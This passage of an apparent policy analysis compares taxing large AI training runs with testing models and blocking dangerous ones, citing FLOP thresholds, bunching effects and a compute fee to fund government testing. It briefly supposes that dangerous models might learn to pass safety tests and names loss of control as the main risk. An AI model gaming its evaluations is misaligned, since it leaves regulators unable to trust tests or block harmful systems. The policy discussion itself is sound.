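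A testing threshold can also cause bunching, but much less. In the earlier model, a developer that expects to pass a $2 million test will cut its run to avoid the test only if it had planned to use less than about 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the tax on whole runs, the cutoff was 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A tax does better than testing models and blocking the dangerous ones when large runs are all about equally dangerous. Tests then give a regulator little reason to block one model rather than another, while a tax leads every developer to cut back. Large runs could be about equally dangerous if the main danger is losing control of AI and every increase in scale brings that closer. Tests could also be little help in deciding which models to block if dangerous models learn to pass them.

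A government can also test models and pay for the tests with a small fee on compute. Faivre and Cen want AI taxes to fund oversight, and point out that tobacco companies already pay fees that support their own regulation. If tests on 20 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP cost $40 million, a fee of 2 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP, or $2 million a run, would cover them. Congress set aside at most a quarter of that total in fiscal year 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office whose work includes testing AI models.
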